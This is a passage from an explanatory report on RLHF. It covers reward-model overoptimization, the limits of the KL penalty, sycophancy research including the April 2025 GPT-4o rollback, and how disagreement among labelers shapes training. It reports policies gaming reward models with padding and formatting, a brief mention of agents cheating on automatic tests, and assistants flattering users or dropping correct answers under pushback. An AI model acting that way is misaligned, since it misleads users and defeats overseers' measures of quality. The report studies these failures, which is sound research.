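Lists were an exception. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. In the models' training data, when only one of two answers had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%, yet reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the rewritten pairs with added jargon, possibly because people like a technical term where it fits, while a reward model keeps raising the score as more jargon is added. The samples are small and a model wrote all the answers, so the average pattern is more reliable than the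 figure for any one feature.

Some of what looks like exploitation is just models giving people what they prefer. Nathan Lambert, author of the *RLHF Book*, argues in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that average users prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy, and that style has real value for readers. But votes can be exploited too. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. It wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji and reached second place. The released version later ranked far lower.

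### What kept the problem manageable

The simplest defense is to stop training early. Developers can save copies of the policy during training and keep the best one. But the reward model can't identify the best copy, because its scores keep rising even after quality starts to fall. Developers have to measure quality another way, and human comparisons cost money.

Lambert describes an easier check that Anthropic used. Researchers there split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained the policy against one, and scored its answers with both. A widening gap between the scores suggests that the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model. But both models learn from the same pool of labelers, so if labelers favor long answers, both scores will rise as the policy exploits that preference, and the check won't detect it.

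Lambert calls the KL penalty the main control used in practice. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings, and the length experiments by Singhal and colleagues suggest that it does not always hold. When they removed the penalty from training that rewarded only length, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

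Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, which cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. The new policy won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO, so the stronger penalty had removed some of the improvement along with the extra length.

Fresh comparisons address the cause of the problem by training the reward model on the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by $b\,d \log k$ compared with a single round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, which they did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes later work on repeated RLHF in which retraining similarly slowed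 overoptimization, but each round brought less improvement.

Larger reward models also help. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the data. But neither a larger reward model nor fresh comparisons will correct a preference that labelers really have or that their instructions give them.

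### Where a small KL divergence guarantees nothing

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer has a reward error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Then one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers once in every thousand replies, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.006. Answers with errors above a million make up one in a trillion ordinary answers, and giving them once in a million replies adds just as much reward with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. By using ever rarer answers, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount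 with almost no KL penalty and no real improvement. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy would need a KL divergence of about 500.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. A policy can hardly learn from answers so rare that it never writes them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched directly for high-scoring strings of text, the best one was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 to gain 0.03 points of reward. Capping the reward would also close this loophole.

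Kwa and colleagues proved that, with light-tailed errors, relaxing the KL penalty can increase true quality without limit, but only if the errors are unrelated to quality. The falling curves from OpenAI's experiments suggest that real errors don't meet that condition. So KL regularization can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has, as Kwa and colleagues concluded.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

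DPO policies also get worse with too much training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same comparisons. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

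Quality rose and then fell for all three methods. With a weak constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse with further training. OpenAI's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold reward. The policies' accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred was only weakly related to how well they wrote, so developers could not have used it to detect the decline.

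Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that constrain the policy too little. The loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so many different policies can fit the comparisons about equally well, including some that write badly. A correction for length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline. Larger models did better. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

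### Correcting one bias at a time

Recent work on reward models shows partial progress. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. General accuracy stayed about the same.

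*One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to several reward models whose developers had already tried to remove length bias. The correction changed the scores of shorter answers by less than 10%, but in one model it changed the scores of long answers by up to 20%. This suggests that the developers' earlier efforts had worked for most answers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for length alone pushes the policy toward other features that raise the score, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. The paper cites evidence that the order of the answers, extra blank space and invented supporting details also affect current reward models' scores. Answers can grow longer even when a checklist replaces learned preferences. In one case the paper cites, about 90% of the checklist's weight was on things an answer should include, which longer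 answers are more likely to contain.

Researchers are therefore testing many biases together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on appearance will fail on these cases.

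### How the early predictions did

Amodei and colleagues' 2016 warning about Goodhart's law described the mechanism very well. Answer length is comparable to bleach use in their cleaning robot example, since it normally goes along with thoroughness, but a policy optimized for length produces padding. Their other concern, that a neural network might give absurdly high scores to behavior absent from its training data, fits the garbled Reddit summaries.

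The findings of the 2018 Atari experiments also held up. Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents exploit a fixed reward model and that continued feedback corrects this. In language models, training against a fixed reward model again led to a decline. The evidence on fresh feedback is more mixed, because it helps with the reward model's errors but not with labelers' own tastes. The Atari experiments had shown the same limit, as people trying to give good feedback sometimes rewarded the wrong play. InstructGPT's hedging may have had a similar cause.

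The prediction that reward hacking would grow with the complexity of agents and tasks was less accurate, at least in these tests. OpenAI's larger policy overoptimized no more than its smaller one, and the larger DPO models overoptimized less. The tests covered only short answers and a narrow range of model sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that could. The evidence from agents that cheat on automatic tests is separate and less reassuring.

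Researchers clearly predicted the cause of overoptimization but not its symptoms. The early examples came from robots and games, where exploitation tends to look absurd, and they gave little hint that in language models it would most often produce wordy, cautious answers with too many bullet points. These answers were less harmful than the early examples but harder to notice, because each one looked reasonable and many people preferred them.

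## Why do trained assistants flatter their users, and did anyone foresee it?

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An assistant may agree with a false claim, back down from a correct answer when the user objects, or approve of how the user treated somebody, which can't be checked by looking up a fact. Sycophancy is harder to notice than excessive length or too many lists, because a user who is wrong usually can't tell that the assistant is going along with the mistake.

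### Cotra's eight-year-old

The nearest prediction on record is Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), a blog post about AI systems far more powerful than any that existed then. Cotra compared the people training such a system to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by how they behave in a trial. Some applicants are saints who want to help, and some are schemers who will behave well until they have control. Others are sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, regardless of the consequences.

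The reasoning applies directly to RLHF. Evaluators will sometimes mistakenly approve of bad behavior that looks good, and a model that pursues approval may learn that behavior. But Cotra's examples were extreme frauds. A financial adviser model puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and a biotechnology model secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly produce the cures. Both models mislead people about events in the world, but neither flatters users by praising a bad poem or dropping a correct answer because the user seemed doubtful.

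Cotra therefore identified the cause and supplied the name that later researchers adopted, but did not describe the form of sycophancy that users first encountered. The post gives no date or probability, and it concerns powerful models, so flattery from ordinary chatbots is only weak evidence for its larger prediction. Irving and Askell's 2019 prediction is no closer to what users encountered, because it concerned wrong answers that sound plausible to any judge, whereas a sycophantic answer depends on what a particular user believes.

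### Are base models already sycophantic?

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for a simple kind of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each prompt began with a user's short biography, which revealed the user's views on politics, philosophy or research into natural language processing, and ended with a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Larger models, including every model with at least 22 billion parameters, strongly tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views.

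Surprisingly, Perez and colleagues found similar levels of sycophancy whether a model had gone through many steps of RLHF or none. They suggested that base models learn sycophancy from internet text, in which people with similar views often talk to each other.

A blogger known as nostalgebraist found this odd, because there is no obvious reason for a base model to predict that the assistant in a transcript shares the user's opinions. In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran the NLP questions on OpenAI's models. A model with no tendency to agree would side with the user about 50% of the time. The base model davinci did so 53.7% of the time, and a newer one, davinci-002, did so 53.5% of the time. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions,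 were clearly sycophantic.

Readers of the post looked for a flaw in the comparison. Perez asked whether the two analyses had calculated agreement differently. They had, but switching to Anthropic's measure barely changed the results. Another reader noticed that the prompts lacked Anthropic's phrase "I believe the best answer is". Adding it moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Somebody with access to GPT-4's base model also got 56.7%, on 1,000 questions. Perez had said that Anthropic's "base" models had not been trained as assistants, but a suspicion remained that they had received some such training.

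Nobody in the exchange explained the difference. The companies trained on different text, so each company's results may hold for its own models. OpenAI's results refute the idea that every large base model will be strongly sycophantic. But they don't show that reinforcement learning causes sycophancy, because text-davinci-002 was already sycophantic and, by Christiano's account, had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

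### Five assistants under pressure

Multiple-choice questions with biographies are an artificial test. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied free-form answers from five assistants then in public use: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They ran four tests:

- Biased feedback. The user asked for comments on a math solution, an argument or a poem. Adding "I really like" or "I wrote" made the comments more positive, and expressing dislike made them more negative, though the text itself was the same.
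- Pushback. After the assistant answered a factual question, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even when they had rated their confidence as high. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- Suggested answers. The user proposed a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure". This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
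- Repeated mistakes. The user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. Assistants often analyzed the poem as that poet's work.

The poetry test is the clearest evidence that ignorance doesn't explain sycophancy, because the researchers used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly when asked. The pushback results are more ambiguous, because a model that is often wrong should sometimes reconsider when a user objects. But an assistant that apologizes for 98% of its correct answers when challenged isn't reconsidering, and its apologies don't help the user judge whether an answer was wrong.

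Sharma and colleagues tested whether labelers were the source of the flattery, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict the labelers' choices from those features. The model predicted 71.3% of new comparisons correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance that labelers would prefer an answer by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, although labelers also favored truthful answers.

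The effect of training on these preferences was mixed. The team used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Picking from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, it gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Sycophancy was already present before that stage, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

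The reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the dialogue it was scoring began with a request for truthful answers. Without that request, across 266 common misconceptions, it rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually rated it above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

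### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same kind of training can increase sycophancy in one case and reduce it in another. In their account, labelers slightly favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and optimization then makes high-scoring answers more common.

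The last step follows from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The share of sycophantic answers after training is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\, e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

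where both averages on the right are over the reference model's own answers to the prompt. If the penalty is strong, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Substituting that and dropping terms in $1/\beta^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[g] + \mathbb{E}[g\,r]/\beta}{1 + \mathbb{E}[r]/\beta} \approx \mathbb{E}[g] + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[r]\Big)$$

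The expression in the last brackets is the covariance between $g$ and $r$, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. So, to first order, sycophancy changes by its covariance with the learned reward, divided by $\beta$. The same derivation applies to other properties of an answer. If $g$ is the number of words or bullet points, the formula predicts whether answers will get longer or more heavily formatted.

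Because $g$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form:

$$\text{Cov}(g, r) = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training, and the bracket is the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score gap of 0.2 points. Suppose also that the reference model agrees with the user in 30% of its answers, and that all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another. With $\beta = 1$, the approximation gives a rise in agreement to 34.2%, and the exact figure is 34.4%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the approximation no longer works, and the exact figure is 76%, so a slight preference among labelers more than doubles the model's rate of agreement.

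Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, sycophancy grows most when the reference model already gives both answers often, and little when it rarely agrees with the false belief. If it agrees in only one answer in a thousand, the same training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises that to about 7 in a thousand.

Whether the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average depends on labelers' average log-odds of preferring them, taken over pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, rather than on which kind of answer wins more often. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are slightly negative and the reward model scores it lower on average. A few cases in which labelers firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Under strong optimization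 the reverse can also happen, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate even though the average agreeing answer scores lower.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which the user held a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and more so when there were more answers to choose from. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the other questions. The outcome therefore depends on which questions a test contains, which probably explains some of the mixed results in the 2023 experiments.

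Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

where each $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers of that kind. In the example above, $\lambda$ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model on a given prompt, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it gives up as little as possible of what training achieved.

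The penalty keeps sycophancy from rising but does not remove any that the reference model already had. It also requires a detector for false beliefs in the prompt and agreement in the answer, even when both are only implied. A policy trained against that detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty, but they point to a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a cruder measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

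They also suggest that labelers' bias may come from favoring answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. OpenAI used that kind of feedback in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the updated model uncritically praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

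OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 with much more detail. According to it, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

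The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of the changes. The explanation fits the amplification theory well, but outsiders can't verify it.

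The tests before release should have been able to catch the problem, but none of them measured it:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- In a trial on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Staff who tried it by hand did not report sycophancy. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

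OpenAI went with good test results over a few testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was especially misleading because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem, and approval can't show whether users like an answer for a bad reason.

By then sycophancy was a known problem. Sharma and colleagues had published their tests for it 18 months earlier, and OpenAI's own written rules for its models discouraged it. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user data looked good. It also said it had underestimated how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

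Other developers may have chosen some sycophancy deliberately. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, Mikhail Parakhin, formerly of Microsoft, said that sycophantic behavior was trained in with RLHF after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. By this account, which is one person's recollection, the people training the model knew what they were rewarding.

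### Approval of what people do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of how assistants respond to users' personal conduct, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They call flattery about a user's conduct social sycophancy, and it can occur even when the assistant contradicts the user. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with what the user said but still protects their self-image.

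The team tested 11 models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, between March and August 2025. The GPT-4o version was from November 2024, before the widely criticized update. Another language model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Material | Models endorsed the action | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | About 87% | 39% |
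| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0%, by selection |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions | 47% | None given |

The study's headline finding, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread as a relative increase. For the advice questions, the published chart gives each model's difference from the 39% human rate, which averages 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did. Cheng and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 49, but it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. If they averaged those figures, the result combines a comparison with people, a comparison in which the human rate was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, and a figure with no human rate to compare against.

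The 87% also needs careful reading because it leaves out answers that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication. Human checkers could not reliably tell those two kinds apart, according to the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The rate therefore shows that models usually sided with the user when they took a clear side, but they took no clear side on most questions. Cheng and colleagues report that models still endorsed users far more often than people did when the excluded answers were counted in other ways.

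Rates on the Reddit posts also varied widely by model, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder. One poster had left trash hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how such answers affect people. In two of them, about 1,600 people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who received approval rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right. They were also 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to apologize or put things right, with the smallest effects in the live conversations. When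 participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Neither a machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened these effects. Yet participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the approving model again.

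The experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from harsh criticism making people more contrite. The study measured people's intentions immediately after a conversation, not what they later did.

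The finding about ratings matters most for RLHF, because people can rate a conversation more highly even when it leaves them less willing to repair a relationship. This is much closer to Cotra's child, who hires whoever makes them happiest, than to the Ponzi schemes.

### Preference data, rubrics and user profiles

If labelers' preferences cause sycophancy, preference data should contain many choices that reward unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for such choices in three collections of human judgments: Anthropic's comparisons from 2022, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose annotators live in five countries. They separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a true claim, from agreement where the user needed correction.

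| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People mildly preferred agreement, often most clearly where it was appropriate. When the user was wrong, their preferences varied by dataset. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, people favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but slightly favored the less agreeable answer in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

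It does weaken the idea that people generally want flattery, but a mild preference may be enough to produce sycophancy. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, more than the 55% in the example above. Whether optimization turns that preference into sycophancy depends on whether the reward model learns to tell when a user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases in which agreement was justified, but they did not train a model on the data to test this.

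Flattery can also come from the written rubrics that many developers now give to a language model so it can judge answers in place of human labelers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model against rubrics for 20 values. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress it. The difference is small, and the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

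The largest effect came from giving the model information about the user, not from training. Assistants increasingly receive a profile of the user or a record of past conversations along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the supposed writer. Placing that profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text itself was not the cause. The effect shrank to 2.4 points when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message. OpenAI had also noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though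 it had no evidence of a broad effect.

These are also the most recent measurements across many assistants. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% in a group that included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. The messages were deliberately difficult and the users were synthetic, so the rates don't measure how often real users encounter sycophancy. But Claude models had the lowest rates, which shows that a capable assistant can almost entirely avoid this kind of agreement, at least on a test of single messages. On average, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and 14% with those who seemed open to it.

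## What happens when the people giving feedback disagree?

Christiano and colleagues designed the 2017 method around one person's judgment and treated inconsistent choices as random error. This works for Pong, where everyone agrees on what winning means. When labelers compare written answers, one may prefer a short reply and another a long one without either making a mistake.

### How often people agree

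When OpenAI and Anthropic applied the method to language, they measured how often two people picked the same answer from a pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Training labelers with each other | 73% |
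| | Held-out labelers with each other | 77% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researchers with labelers | 63% |

OpenAI had trained its summary labelers to match the researchers' judgments. Anthropic let its labelers decide what "helpful" meant and selected them for good writing, which probably explains some of the gap in agreement. InstructGPT's training labelers had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers. The held-out labelers had not taken the test, yet they agreed with each other slightly more often.

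A figure like 73% doesn't tell us whether people make mistakes or want different things. Each of these situations would produce it:

- Everyone has the same preferences, but each person picks the wrong answer 16% of the time.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but on every question 16% of people sincerely prefer the less popular answer.
- People agree completely on 46% of questions and split evenly on the rest.

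Labels from more people would show which questions divide them, but not why. Asking the same person the same question again is more informative. If people share the same preferences but err at random 16% of the time, each will repeat their earlier choice only 73% of the time, whereas people who make no mistakes and disagree because their preferences differ will repeat it every time.

OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed more often, about 95% of the time, on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that many of their differences came from oversights or different readings of the task, although they may also have persuaded each other. InstructGPT's labelers rarely had the chance to discuss a comparison, because most went to only one person to save money.

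### How a 60% majority gets 98% of the answers

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a gap between the two scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{0.6}{0.4} = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

Suppose also that the reference model gives both answers equally often, and that the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1. The ideal policy then has odds of

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{(\log 1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

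The trained model therefore gives answer A about 98% of the time. It would give the majority's answer 88% of the time if the majority were 55%, and 60% of the time if it were 51%. The model's answers would match the 60/40 split among labelers only at $\beta = 1$.

The calculation is the same whether six people in ten always choose A or every person chooses A six times in ten. Giving A nearly every time is sensible if everyone leans slightly toward A, but if 40% of people firmly prefer B, those people almost never get the answer they want.

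### RLHF as a voting rule

When there are more than two possible answers, the one a majority prefers can still lose. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity or the instructions the labeler was following.

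They proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of judgments that favor $a$ over $b$. To see why, consider how fitting works. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the formula predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It settles when the two match for every answer:

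$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

The left side increases with $r_a$, so answers with a higher average win rate get higher scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, none of which holds exactly in real training.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two. But red has the highest Borda count, because it wins seven of its ten individual comparisons and blue wins six.

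Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes scores red about 0.3 points higher than blue. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting odds, the trained model would answer "red" about 95% of the time. If the data had compared only red and blue, it would have answered "blue" 98% of the time. Including green reverses the result, even though it is nobody's favorite color. A developer's choice of which answers to compare can therefore determine whose preference the model follows.

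Red is a defensible choice because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Borda count tends to favor such consensus options (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026).

Borda count's handling of strength of preference is harder to defend. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose, with invented values, that mentioning them lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 point each and raises it by 100 points each for the other 20%. The average benefit is 19.2 points, but the comparisons go four to one against mentioning them. At $\beta = 0.1$, those odds become about a million to one.

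Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) is more optimistic because it assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less, so the vote shares carry some information about strength. Let benefits run from 0 to 1, and let a person prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(s(u_a - u_b))$, where $u$ is the benefit to that person. The best answer's average benefit is then at most

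$$\left(\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}\right)^2$$

times that of the answer with the highest Borda count. The limit is 1.17 at $s = 1$ but 25 at $s = 10$, when people choose consistently even if they care only moderately.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the standard method still ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every answer. The 2017 assumption was therefore reasonable for errors, but it fails when people want different things.

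### What do people disagree about?

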